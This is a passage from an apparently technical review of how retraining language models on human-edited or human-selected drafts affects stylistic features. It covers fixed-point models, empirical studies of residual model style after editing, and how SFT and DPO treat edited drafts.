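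Suppose people choose between two drafts and, when only one has the sign-off, pick that one 60% of the time. If the sign-off is rare, about 2*p* of the pairs contain it, so its frequency rises from *p* to about 1.2*p* in the chosen drafts. With four drafts and the same strength of preference, *A* is 1.33 and the break-even removal rate is 25%, so a fairly weak preference can cancel out a substantial amount of editing.

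This matters because some developers, such as Baichuan, combine selection with editing. If people with this preference choose between two drafts before editing, the frequency after selection is 1.2*p* − 0.2*p*², since selection has less effect when most drafts already contain the feature. Adding this step to the illustrative model changes the fixed points considerably:

| | Fixed point with editing only | Fixed point with selection, then editing |
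|---|---|---|
| Selective editors | 10% | 25% |
| Light editors | 40% | 86% |
| Heavy editors | 40% | 45% |

Under the light editors, the line now grows from 60% to 63.6%, 66.8% and 69.7% in the first three rounds, so it is being reinforced rather than merely persisting. The light and heavy editors also no longer lead to the same end point, even though the ratio of their rates is the same. Once something pushes a feature upwards, the amount of editing affects its final level as well as how fast it gets there.

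Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without any editing, the average reward keeps rising by an amount that depends on how much rewards still vary, until the rewards no longer vary. The model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs among those it could produce at the start. In the two-draft example, a phrase that began in 1% of drafts would appear in more than half of them after 25 rounds, and eventually in all of them.

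They also connect this process to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to obtain a high reward but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. When people choose from very many candidates, *t* rounds of selection and retraining have the same result as one run of RLHF with a penalty proportional to 1/*t*. Each round therefore weakens the model's tie to its original style, even though no one intends this.

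Selection, unlike editing, can't introduce anything new. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem on lost diversity therefore doesn't apply to a loop in which editors regularly add what is missing, but it does apply to features that people never edit but that affect their choices.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the analysis to people with different and inconsistent tastes. They find that the loop still converges, but that a small change in rewards can reverse the result. For example, if people favour the draft with the sign-off 51% of the time, the sign-off eventually ends every answer, while at 49% it disappears. Mixing in data from a fixed reference source prevents this sensitivity. Their proof requires the reference share of the training data to exceed 1 − 1/*K*, where *K* is the number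 of drafts people choose between. This threshold is half for two drafts and three quarters for four.

### Features that editors never touch

If editors never touch a feature and nothing amplifies it, nothing pulls its frequency back to a fixed point, so it drifts by chance, like the phrases in the earlier sampling example. Suppose each round uses 1,000 edited drafts. After 100 rounds, an untouched feature that started at 40% will typically be about 15 percentage points above or below that, and the spread keeps growing. Under the light editors, whose fixed point is also 40%, the typical deviation levels off at about 5 points. Even very light editing can keep a feature near its fixed point if editors both add and remove it.

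*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difference in linear regression. Without outside feedback, each model's estimate differs from the previous one only by random noise. Larger samples reduce that noise but don't move the estimate closer to the truth.

A feature may also change because models learn some patterns more readily than others. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied this in human language, which each generation learns from the one before. Their learners start with a *prior*, their expectations before hearing any examples, and update it based on what the previous generation says. If each learner then picks a language at random in proportion to its updated beliefs, the probability of picking each language converges over the generations to its probability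 under the prior. The original language eventually has no influence, and the number of examples each generation hears doesn't affect the end point.

A learner's prior might have the same weight as 25 examples, 80% of which contain the sign-off. If the learner trains on 100 texts each round, the expected frequency of the sign-off moves a fifth of the way towards 80% each time. Editors would have the same effect if they added the sign-off to 16% of the drafts that lacked it and removed it from 4% of the drafts that had it. The prior can therefore have the same effect as a second group of editors, and it also affects features that human editors ignore.

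If the selective editors correct this learner's drafts, the frequency settles at 49%, between the editors' fixed point of 10% and the learner's prior of 80%. With 10,000 edited texts per round, it settles at about 11%. The amount of data now matters because the editors add information from outside the chain, and with more data that information outweighs the prior.

The comparison suggests that the result depends on which model a developer fine-tunes in each round, though a language model isn't literally one of these learners. If every round starts from the same pre-trained model, that model's habits influence the result each time. If each round instead continues from the latest model, the starting habits already reflect the earlier edits, and in the simple example the prior only slows the movement towards the editors' fixed point.

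### Correction towards an outside standard

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, give a more direct treatment of corrected output. They define an ideal *correction function* that mixes the current model's output with that of the best achievable model, the one that fits the real data as closely as possible. If the correction has strength *s*, then

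corrected output = (current output + *s* × best output) / (1 + *s*).

For a single feature, this has the same form as the editing model. The selective editors correspond to an *s* of 0.25 and a best model that uses the sign-off in 10% of answers. Gillman and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, correction divides the bound on the error carried from one round to the next by 1 + *s*. This reduction applies in every round, so even a weak correction has a large effect over time.

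The formula overstates how thoroughly light editing corrects the model's output. A strength of 0.25 is equivalent to replacing 20% of the output with fresh samples from the best model, which corrects every feature at the same rate. But editors may correct dates and leave greetings alone, so no single value of *s* describes their editing.

The proof also assumes that each round includes real data, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains on edited drafts alone. Without correction, it covers loops with up to about half as much synthetic data as real data. Even with very strong correction, it covers only loops with less synthetic data than real data. In an experiment on generating human motion, correction prevented collapse over 50 generations even with equal amounts of the two. A system based on a physics simulator made those corrections. The laws of physics apply to every movement, whereas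 an editor may have no opinion about most features of a text.

Yi and colleagues study retraining when the standard for selecting examples may be wrong. A *verifier*, which is a person or a stronger model, accepts synthetic examples that fit its own beliefs and rejects the rest. The next model is trained on the accepted examples. Yi and colleagues prove that, as the number of accepted examples grows, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs, even if the truth lies elsewhere. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

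This resembles the result for editing without amplification, in which the amount of editing sets the speed but not the end point. It also means that early progress can be misleading. Suppose 60% of drafts use bullet points, people writing unaided would use them in 20% of answers, and editors have the selective rates of 18% and 2%. After seven rounds the frequency is 20.5%, close to the human level, but it then keeps falling towards 10%. A developer who stopped measuring after seven rounds would conclude that editing had brought the model's use of bullet points to the human level.

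Yi and colleagues tested their theory on an image model first trained on 500 real images of handwritten digits. In each round of retraining, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most convincing 10% of the synthetic ones. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000 images. Retraining without a verifier made the images much worse. With weak verifiers, image quality stopped improving early or even declined.

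A small language model that summarised news articles showed a similar pattern. Over 15 rounds, its scores rose and then levelled off when each round kept only the 12.5% of summaries closest to the reference summaries. Without filtering, the scores fluctuated around their starting value. The filter measured overlap with the reference summaries, so it applied a fixed standard that did not come from the model. People editing a draft for tone or length usually have no such reference text, and the draft may influence what they consider good.

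### When the editors change

All of the fixed points above depend on editors behaving the same way in every round. If editors get used to the model's style, they may stop removing it. Suppose they start with a removal rate of 18%, never add the sign-off, and become 30% less likely to remove it with each round. With a constant removal rate, the sign-off would eventually disappear. With the declining rate, its frequency falls from 60% to about 32% and stays there. The frequency levels off because editors have stopped removing the sign-off, so a stable frequency in later rounds does not show that they chose it as the right one.

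*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback to Ferbach and colleagues' selection model. After each round, people's preferences move part of the way towards the new model's average output. When the model trains only on synthetic outputs that people have selected, almost any type of output can become dominant if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and people's preferences.

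To test this, researchers retrained an image model for 20 rounds using simulated preferences. When the preferences initially favoured aeroplanes, the proportion of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they favoured cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of each training set came from a balanced collection of real images, the mixture stayed close to even in both runs.

Wei and colleagues prove that a large enough share of reference data always leads to a single end point, regardless of where the model and the preferences start. Their condition is extremely cautious. At the preference strength used in their experiments, it would allow only about one synthetic example in ten billion, yet the loop was stable with one in ten. The theorem shows that reference data can overcome the feedback, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much a developer needs.

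Their model covers people who choose between finished outputs, not people who rewrite them. If editors' taste shifted towards the model's style in the same way, their insertion rate for its characteristic phrases might rise and their removal rate might fall. Both changes would raise the fixed point.

The loop may also involve more than one model. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show that when two models train partly on each other's output, using more human-selected data for one can, under some conditions, make its output match its users' preferences less well in the long run. This happens because the change affects the other model, whose output the first model then trains on. A company that collects edits of another company's drafts could face a similar problem, although the paper again studies selection rather than editing.

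A loop of editing and retraining may not converge, even if the editors never change. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models rephrase a sentence up to 50 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. When the models always chose the most probable token, they usually ended up repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences, such as alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Geng and colleagues point out that the process converges only if it has no such cycles and no separate groups of texts that it can't leave, and neither condition is guaranteed.

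Cycles are unlikely to be a serious problem for light human editing, because in the one-feature model a feature's frequency can oscillate only if the removal and insertion rates add up to more than 100%. It is more plausible that texts fall into separate groups, with editors never turning a text from one group into a text from another. For example, if editors never turn a three-paragraph answer into a single sentence, or the reverse, the balance between those two forms depends on the model that wrote the first drafts and on any later drift and amplification.

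Human-written examples have to correct features like these, because editors don't. Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. They wanted each of four image types to make up at least 8% of the output. When evenly distributed reference data made up half of each training set, all four types were below 8% after 20 rounds. When they chose the reference data to protect those four types, all of them stayed above 8%, even though reference data made up only a third of the training set.

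## How much model style remains after people edit a draft

The removal rates in the calculations above are hypothetical. Several research groups have studied how people edit machine-written letters, fiction and translations, and some have compared the results with text that people wrote from scratch. The editors usually removed only part of the machine's style. How much they left depends heavily on which feature the researchers measured.

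### Making a draft sound like its editor

In the most direct test, Baumler and colleagues asked people to edit model drafts for occasions when a personal voice matters. They then compared the edited drafts with model text and with what the same people wrote alone. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the writing of the 81 who finished the study and edited at least one draft.

Each participant picked six occasions from a list of eight, which included wedding vows, apologies and letters of condolence, and listed some details to mention. They wrote two of the texts unaided. OpenAI's o4-mini model used their details to draft the other four, at about 150 words each, and participants spent at least two minutes editing each draft to sound like them. This produced 162 unaided texts and 324 edited drafts. Because participants had supplied the facts, they could concentrate on style, although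 they still reported correcting content in about 31% of the drafts. The researchers found no sign that the model picked up anyone's style from the details, so everyone started from the model's default style.

To compare styles, the researchers used LUAR, a program trained to place texts by the same author close together. They first checked that it worked on this kind of writing. Given one unaided text and 81 candidates, LUAR ranked the other text by the same author first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. It therefore detects some of an individual's style but makes many mistakes.

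The study reports its results as *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *g* of 0.4 means that a random score from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time. A *g* of 1.4 raises that to 84%. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second style program, CISR, and the direction of every result stayed the same:

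| Comparison | *g* (LUAR) | *g* (CISR) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's own unaided texts, after editing compared with before | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Similarity to model text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 | −0.55 |
| Edited text's similarity to the writer's unaided texts, compared with its similarity to model text | −1.43 | −2.30 |
| Similarity among different people's edited texts, compared with their unaided texts | +1.42 | +1.03 |
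| Similarity among different people's edited texts, compared with the model's drafts | −0.69 | −0.66 |

Editing moved the drafts towards the writer's own style and away from the model's, but the edited texts were still much closer to model text than to the writer's unaided writing. In a follow-up analysis, on the occasions that participants rated as most important for personal style, the estimated similarity to their own writing rose from 0.51 to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match, and similarity to model text fell from 0.73 to 0.69. Editing thus reduced the gap between the two by about 42%, from 0.22 to 0.13. Closing the whole gap would only make the text equally close to both, whereas people's unaided writing is presumably closer to their own style than to a model's.

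Edited texts were also more similar to other people's edited texts than to their own writers' unaided work (*g* = 1.14). People's changes brought each text closer to its writer's style than to other people's, but the model style they left in was much the same for everyone. In a training set that pools many editors, the leftover model style would therefore recur throughout, while the human changes would vary from person to person.

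Participants don't seem to have noticed the model style that remained. They rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (*g* = 0.01), and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write unaided in future. Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's (0.24). Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may overlook the model's habits, or that LUAR may measure features that people don't consider part of their style. Either way, editors who are satisfied with a text have no reason to keep changing it.

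The experiment may overstate how much model style ordinary editing removes. An annotator correcting an assistant's answers about canals probably cares less about sounding like themselves than someone writing wedding vows. On occasions where participants thought personal style mattered less, editing reduced similarity to model text by only about half as much. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and most ratings were near the top of the scale.

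Other features of the design could shift the result in the opposite direction. The texts participants wrote unaided were for different occasions from the texts they edited, and someone's apology may not sound much like their birthday speech. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the edited texts look less personal than they were. The occasions were also invented, so participants may have put less effort into an apology that nobody was going to read.

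The style programs have a weakness too, because their developers assumed that each text has one author. One participant added two lines to a draft, with a typo and no space after two of the commas, which was how this person usually typed. LUAR's similarity score rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With the errors corrected it was 0.70, so nearly half of the gain came from the mistakes. A small amount of distinctive human text can therefore change the score of a document that the model mostly wrote.

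### Translators and machine drafts

Professional translators call correcting machine output *post-editing*. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with translations written from scratch, using three datasets that covered five translation directions. The machine translation systems ranged from older rule-based programs to neural networks, the same broad type of technology as today's language models.

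Toral measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. He checked whether the sequence of nouns, verbs and other word classes looked more like the source language or the target language. He also measured how much each translated sentence differed in length from its source, since a translator working freely may expand or condense it. The table shows how raw machine output and its edited version differed from translation from scratch. Negative values mean less varied vocabulary, word-class order closer to the source language, and length closer to the source sentence.

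| Text and direction | Vocabulary variety: raw → edited | Grammatical order: raw → edited | Difference from source length: raw → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.9% → −2.1% | −33.7% → −13.8% | −36.9% → −38.5% |
| News, English to German | −3.6% → −1.8% | −32.3% → −11.3% | −38.5% → −33.4% |
| News, Spanish to German | −5.9% → −1.3% | −20.7% → −8.6% | −21.0% → −25.2% |
| Subtitles, English to German | −10.9% → −3.9% | −18.7% → −6.3% | −18.8% → −3.4% |
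| Subtitles, English to French | −6.0% → −1.2% | −11.1% → −2.0% | −10.9% → +6.7% |
| News, Chinese to English | −7.0% → −4.8% | −3.1% → −3.3% | −9.1% → −9.9% |

Editing recovered between 30% and 81% of the lost variety and between 59% and 82% of the difference in grammatical order. These ranges exclude the Chinese texts, because their editors corrected output from a different system than the one measured in the "raw" figures. In all the news texts, however, the editors kept the length of the machine's sentences, so the edited translations stayed about as close to the length of the source as the raw output did.

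Toral also measured the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, rather than words like "the" and "of". In all six comparisons, that share was lower in edited translations than in those written from scratch. In three of them, it was even lower than in the raw output, so editing had moved the text further from human levels.

Toral points out problems with two of the datasets. In the European news texts, the people translating from scratch worked from Czech originals, while the machines and editors worked from versions in other languages. In the subtitles, professionals did the editing, but volunteers may have done the translating from scratch. The Chinese news texts provide the cleanest comparison because professionals did both the translating and the editing, working from the same originals. The edited texts there keep a modest trace of machine style, with vocabulary 4.8%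 less varied than in translations from scratch.

Toral cites several earlier studies that found post-edited text to be more literal, or less varied in its words and sentence structures. But Daems and colleagues found in 2017 that translation students couldn't pick out post-edited news articles, and neither could a classifier that used 55 linguistic features. These findings are compatible because a 2% difference in average vocabulary can be clear across hundreds of sentences but useless for judging a single article. The average matters more for training data because the model learns from the whole collection.

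More of a model's style may remain after editing when its drafts are better. In the subtitles, edited translations from neural systems had a slightly less varied vocabulary than those from older statistical systems, even though the neural systems were better by the usual measure of how much correction they needed. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) measured editing more directly. Fifteen professionals edited Czech translations from 13 neural systems, and the researchers scored each edited text from 0 to 1 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with its draft. The score was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.80 for the three whose drafts changed least. If a model's drafts improve from round to round, its editors will probably change less of them and so may remove less of its style.

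Editors also change human drafts. Zouhar and colleagues included an existing human translation without identifying it, and it scored 0.90. Some editing therefore reflects preference rather than anything specific to machine drafts.

A second professional made little further difference. For one of the best systems, the overlap with the original draft was 0.80 both after the first editor's changes and after a reviewer's revision. When reviewers received the same system's output unedited, the overlap was 0.92. The reviewers were told to fix only true errors and avoid personal preferences, much as a developer might instruct annotators who check answers for accuracy. None of these scores measures style separately from content, but a text with an overlap of 0.92 can't have lost much of either.

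### What professional writers change

Editors had more freedom and time in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024). The researchers took paragraphs from published fiction, travel writing, essays and similar work, turned each into a writing instruction, and gave these to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B. They told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then edited the 1,057 resulting paragraphs, which averaged 205 words. A batch of 25 took about three hours, or roughly seven minutes per paragraph.

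The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned each one to a category. In an earlier stage, eight writers had described the problems in their own words, and the researchers had merged about 50 labels into seven. The commonest were:

- awkward word choice and phrasing (28% of edits)
- poor sentence structure (20%)
- unnecessary or repetitive explanation (18%)
- clichés (17%)

The rest covered purple prose, a lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses. The proportions were similar for all three models. The models evidently did not write plainly even though they were asked to.

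About 74% of the edits replaced text with wording of similar length, 18% deleted text and 8% inserted it. The researchers classed 70% of the replacements and insertions as preserving the original passage's meaning, although they describe their threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

How much a draft changes depends on who edits it. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. They agreed moderately on which passages to edit but often disagreed about what was wrong with them. One writer called the phrase "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and rewrote it, while another deleted it as unnecessary explanation. Writers also made fewer edits to paragraphs they rated higher. They made about 10 edits to paragraphs rated 2 out of 10 and between two and three to those rated 10.

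The researchers then had 12 of the writers rank three versions of each of 200 paragraphs. Nobody judged a paragraph they had already seen. The human-edited version came first 65% of the time, with an average rank of about 1.5. The version edited by the model, which was given examples of the writers' edits, had an average rank of 1.99. The original drafts averaged 2.51 and came last 60% of the time.

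This is good evidence that editing improves model prose by the standards of trained writers, but weaker evidence of how much model style remains. The judges never compared the edited paragraphs with the published ones that had inspired the instructions, so the rankings don't show how close the editing came to human writing. The model's own edits also ranked above its drafts, so a text can become noticeably better without human editing. The judges came from the same group as the editors, and ordinary readers might care less about purple prose, or even like it.

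### Which habits editors catch

Both Baumler and colleagues and Chakrabarty and colleagues counted what happened to particular habits of the models. Their figures are the closest available to real removal rates:

| Feature of the draft | Editors | Share of occurrences they changed |
|---|---|---|
| "a mix of pride and" and similar phrases | Professional writers | 54% |
| "a constant reminder of his" and similar phrases | Professional writers | 40% |
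| "the weight of past grievances" and similar phrases | Professional writers | 27% |
| Em dashes | Online participants | 23% |
| "exploring", "guiding", "understanding" | Online participants | about 7–13% |

The professional writers' figures are upper limits on how often they removed a pattern, because an edit can change a phrase but keep its pattern. They edited the models' characteristic constructions more often than the online participants removed marked words and punctuation, but the texts and features differ too much for a direct comparison. Even with several minutes per paragraph and a list of faults to look for, the professional writers left the first construction unedited nearly half the time.

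People probably remove what they recognise as AI writing. Em dashes have a reputation as a sign of it, but "understanding" doesn't, although Baumler and colleagues found that it and similar words each appeared dozens of times in the model's text and at most once in what people wrote alone. Participants also added things the model rarely wrote, such as contractions, which were five times as numerous in the edited texts as in the drafts. But some inserted clichés of their own, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives." Neither study reports how often editors added the model's characteristic phrases to drafts that lacked them, so this is still largely unknown.

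Editors change length less, as with the general-purpose answers in *HelpSteer3*. Editing lengthened the Czech translations in the study by Zouhar and colleagues by about 3%, from 21.1 to 21.8 words and punctuation marks per line. That happened to match the existing human translation, so leaving length alone doesn't always cause distortion. It does if the model's drafts are much longer or shorter than what people would write, as they may be when an assistant answers a simple question.

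The evidence on order and framing is much thinner. Baumler and colleagues print two of their participants' texts in full. One is an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant. The editor changed about a third of the words, switched to British spelling and added a joke about causing a scene. An AI detector rated the draft almost certainly machine-written and the edited letter almost certainly human. Yet every sentence of the draft still has a counterpart in the edited version, in the same order. The other text is a set of wedding vows, in which the editor changed about 9% of the words and again kept the whole sequence. Two examples prove little, but they show that a detector can rate an edited text as human even when it keeps the opening, order and ending of the model's draft.

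The professional writers' edits are not much better evidence, because the writers used a tool for selecting and rewriting passages within a single paragraph and never had a longer answer to rearrange. None of these researchers counted how often editors changed the order of a draft's points, the way it opened and closed, or its angle on the subject. They also did not have the same annotators edit some assistant answers and write others from scratch, which would be the most relevant comparison for training data.

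### Problems with measuring what remains

Human edits can make a model's contribution harder to find. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained two programs to mark which parts of English and Russian texts came from a model. When a model had filled gaps in human text, the programs scored 0.83 and 0.84 out of 1 for finding the right passages. On model text that people had edited by hand, the scores fell to 0.66 and 0.73. This is evidence that a model's style does not survive editing intact.

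However, this does not show that the style is gone. The programs still found many of the right passages, and marking where a model's text begins and ends is harder than recognising its style in a whole document. A phrase too short to identify as the model's can still be more common in the edited collection than in human writing.

Some familiar measures of style, such as vocabulary variety, may be misleading for edited text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared human writing with text from eight language models and found that the models' vocabulary was more varied by about two standard deviations. In the translations Toral studied, the machines' vocabulary was less varied than people's. Reduced variety was therefore a sensible trace to look for in machine translation, but using it to assess drafts from newer models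 could miss the effect or even make it appear reversed.

Shan and colleagues also examined human text that a model had edited. Its vocabulary was only slightly more varied than that of the human originals, and its *entropy*, here a measure of how evenly a text uses its words, was lower. Fully generated text had higher entropy than human writing, which means that model editing left traces of its own instead of a weaker version of the fully generated style. They did not study people editing model text, so it is unclear whether human editing also creates a distinct style instead of a blend. The low share of content words in post-edited translations is a hint that it might.

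Another approach tries to measure the human contribution by comparing how well a language model predicts the text with and without the person's input. If the input makes the text 60% less unpredictable, the person gets 60% of the credit. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found a simple way to inflate this score. They asked models to include a few meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", in news articles. The codes are almost impossible to predict unless they appear in the prompt, so copying them greatly increased the person's share of the credit. In one case, the same articles averaged 85% human when the scoring model's prompt included the codes and 15% when it did not.

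The method weights each part of a text by how surprising it is, regardless of its importance. Suppose an article contains 400 units of surprise and the prompt explains 40% of them. Adding codes worth another 100 units, of which the prompt explains 95%, raises the total score to 51%. The same arithmetic would distort the score of an edited draft. The editor would get a lot of credit for inserting an unusual name but no direct credit for deleting a paragraph of filler, since deleted words are not scored.

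The score also depends on who is recorded as the author of the input. If a model wrote a draft but the record lists it as the person's own work, a lightly edited version would look almost entirely human when scored against it. Amin and colleagues prove that when a model could have written the recorded input, any method that relies on the transcript alone can be wrong by at least half of the contribution in question. Developers who collect edits can avoid this problem by keeping each original draft, which shows what the editor changed. To measure how far the edited text is from what the editor would have written unaided, they also need some answers that the editor wrote without seeing a draft.

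## What one round of training learns from an edited draft

A developer who keeps the original drafts can also choose how to train on the edits. SFT uses only the edited text, while DPO compares it with the draft. The same edits can leave a stylistic habit almost unchanged under one method and nearly eliminate it under the other.

### SFT and the words nobody changed

For a prompt *x* and an edited text *y*′, SFT minimises

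−[log π(*y*′₁ | *x*) + log π(*y*′₂ | *x*, *y*′₁) + log π(*y*′₃ | *x*, *y*′₁, *y*′₂) + …],

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Every token of the edited text has a term in this sum, whoever wrote it.

Suppose the model gives the corrected year in the Suez answer a probability of 5% and each of the 40 untouched words a probability of 90%. A training step raises the model's raw score for each target word in proportion to one minus its probability. That is 0.95 for the year and 0.1 for each untouched word, so the increases for the 40 untouched words add up to 4, more than four times the increase for the year.

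But over many drafts, the small pushes can cancel out. A model that samples at its usual temperature writes a word it gives 90% probability in nine drafts out of ten, and something else in the tenth. If nobody edits that spot, training raises the word's score by 0.1 nine times and lowers it by 0.9 once, which adds up to zero. Unedited text then preserves the model's habits without strengthening them, and only the editors' changes have a systematic effect.

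The balance fails if the model always writes its most probable word, a method called *greedy decoding*. The 90% word then appears in all ten drafts, and all ten raise its score. SFT makes the word more common even though no editor added it, just as the "nurse" label spread in the earlier example. Misra and colleagues generated their drafts greedily, so their SFT models probably received some of this reinforcement.

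In their proofs, Misra and colleagues identify the target of SFT as the distribution of texts that users produce by editing the reference model's drafts. If 60% of drafts end with "I hope this helps!" and editing reduces that to 50%, the target is 50%, however many examples the developer collects.

### DPO and the words both texts share

DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(*y*′ | *x*)/π_ref(*y*′ | *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*) ] ),

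where *y* is the draft, π_ref is the reference model and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a smaller β, the model moves further from the reference on the same evidence.

The reference model doesn't change during training, so what matters is log π(*y*′ | *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*). Suppose both texts begin with the same words *s*, then differ (*e*′ in the edited text, *e* in the draft), and then continue with the same words *t*. The difference becomes

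[log π(*e*′ | *x*, *s*) − log π(*e* | *x*, *s*)] + [log π(*t* | *x*, *s*, *e*′) − log π(*t* | *x*, *s*, *e*)].

The shared opening cancels because log π(*s* | *x*) appears once with each sign. The words of the shared ending follow *e*′ in one text and *e* in the other, so their terms don't cancel. DPO raises the probability of these words after the correction and lowers it after the mistake.

In the Suez answer, the sign-off comes after the year. If the model predicts it equally well after "1869" and "1859", the push toward the sign-off after the right year and the push away from it after the wrong one nearly cancel. If the model distinguishes the two contexts, it learns to use the sign-off more after "1869" and less after "1859". A model that has learned the right year could then use the sign-off more often, although the effect is probably small.

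A draft that the user accepts unchanged contributes nothing to DPO training, because the draft and the final version are identical and the difference between their log-probabilities is always zero. SFT, by contrast, trains on that draft as a full example of what to write.

If the editor only deletes the sign-off, the two versions match up to that point. The edited version then has an end-of-answer marker, while the draft has "I hope this helps!" followed by the same marker. Both SFT and DPO train the model to stop earlier. SFT trains it to stop there as often as the edited texts do. DPO keeps training it to prefer the edited version to the draft by a wider margin, so it can end up writing shorter answers than the edited texts.

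DPO also lowers the probability of the end marker in the longer draft, which might make a model worse at stopping. In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, despite a search over training settings. The researchers cut off every method's output once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters. It isn't clear whether this change to the end marker's probability caused the repetition, but training on shorter edited texts evidently doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

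### What the theorems promise

DPO assumes that the chance of preferring one text to another depends on the difference between their scores. Misra and colleagues show that edits meet this assumption if their balance equation holds. For any two texts, the model may draft the first and a user may edit it into the second, or the reverse. The equation gives the relative frequency of these two directions the form that DPO requires.

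In the sign-off example, the selective editors remove the line from 18% of the drafts that have it and add it to 2% of the drafts that don't. Since 60% of drafts start with the line, the editors delete it from 10.8% of all drafts and add it to 0.8%, a ratio of 13.5 to 1. With β set to 1, DPO multiplies the model's odds of leaving the line out by that ratio, from 40:60 to 9:1, so after one round the line ends 10% of answers. This is the editors' fixed point, which SFT would approach only over many rounds.

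The same calculation for all three hypothetical groups of editors gives these frequencies after one round:

| | Selective editors | Light editors | Heavy editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drafts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After SFT | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| After DPO, β = 1 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| After DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.8% | 23% | 23% |
| After DPO, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These figures hold if each pair differs only in the sign-off, data is plentiful and training reaches the minimum of the loss. The light and heavy editors give the same result under DPO because the target depends only on the ratio of deletions to insertions. How often editors act changes only the number of useful pairs.

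The bottom row shows how training can overcorrect. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), which trains models to make small repairs to code, set β to 0.1 for DPO. At that value, fully minimising the loss would almost eliminate the sign-off, even though the selective editors left it in 82% of the drafts that had it. Developers stop training well before that point, so the result also depends on how long they train.

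Misra and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the general result for SFT. They measure a model's shortfall by how much more editing its drafts need than the optimum's, together with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With enough examples, SFT's shortfall is at most

ε + a constant × (1 − γ) × *D*,

where *D* is the original model's average distance from the optimum and γ is the smallest chance, over all prompts, that one edit produces the best response. The proof has two steps. SFT learns the edited distribution with an error that shrinks as data grows, and Lemma 1 limits how far that distribution is from the optimum. Collecting four times as many edits halves ε, but it doesn't reduce the second term. A second version of the bound uses an average over prompts and can be tighter.

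Theorem 2 has no such leftover term for DPO. With enough pairs, the shortfall is at most ε, even if each edit is light. The required number of pairs is proportional to

*C* / (β² σ′(−*V*)² ε²),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. *C* measures *coverage*, or how well the pairs distinguish between the models the developer might end up with. If no editor ever turns a three-paragraph answer into a single sentence, the data contains no comparison between them, and *C* can be very large. *V* limits how far the trained model may move from the reference on any response. Raising *V* from near 0 to 5 multiplies the required number of pairs by about 1,400, so a large change in style can be expensive to guarantee.

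Both theorems give upper bounds, so they don't prove that DPO beats SFT on a given dataset. Their optimum also depends on the reference model, so neither method pushes the model to drop a habit that editors never change.

### A test with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on summaries and emails edited by language models rather than people. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and Qwen 3 32B edited them to suit hidden preferences such as bullet points, brevity or a question-and-answer format. The preferences depended on the kind of source article, and Llama had to infer them from the edits.

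A thorough editor applied every preference on the list, while a light editor applied a random selection. After training, each model wrote 200 new drafts, all for the thorough editor. Each draft's score was the number of tokens the editor inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the draft. A lower score is better, and it can exceed 1 if the editor adds a lot of text.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, light editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, light editors |
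|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

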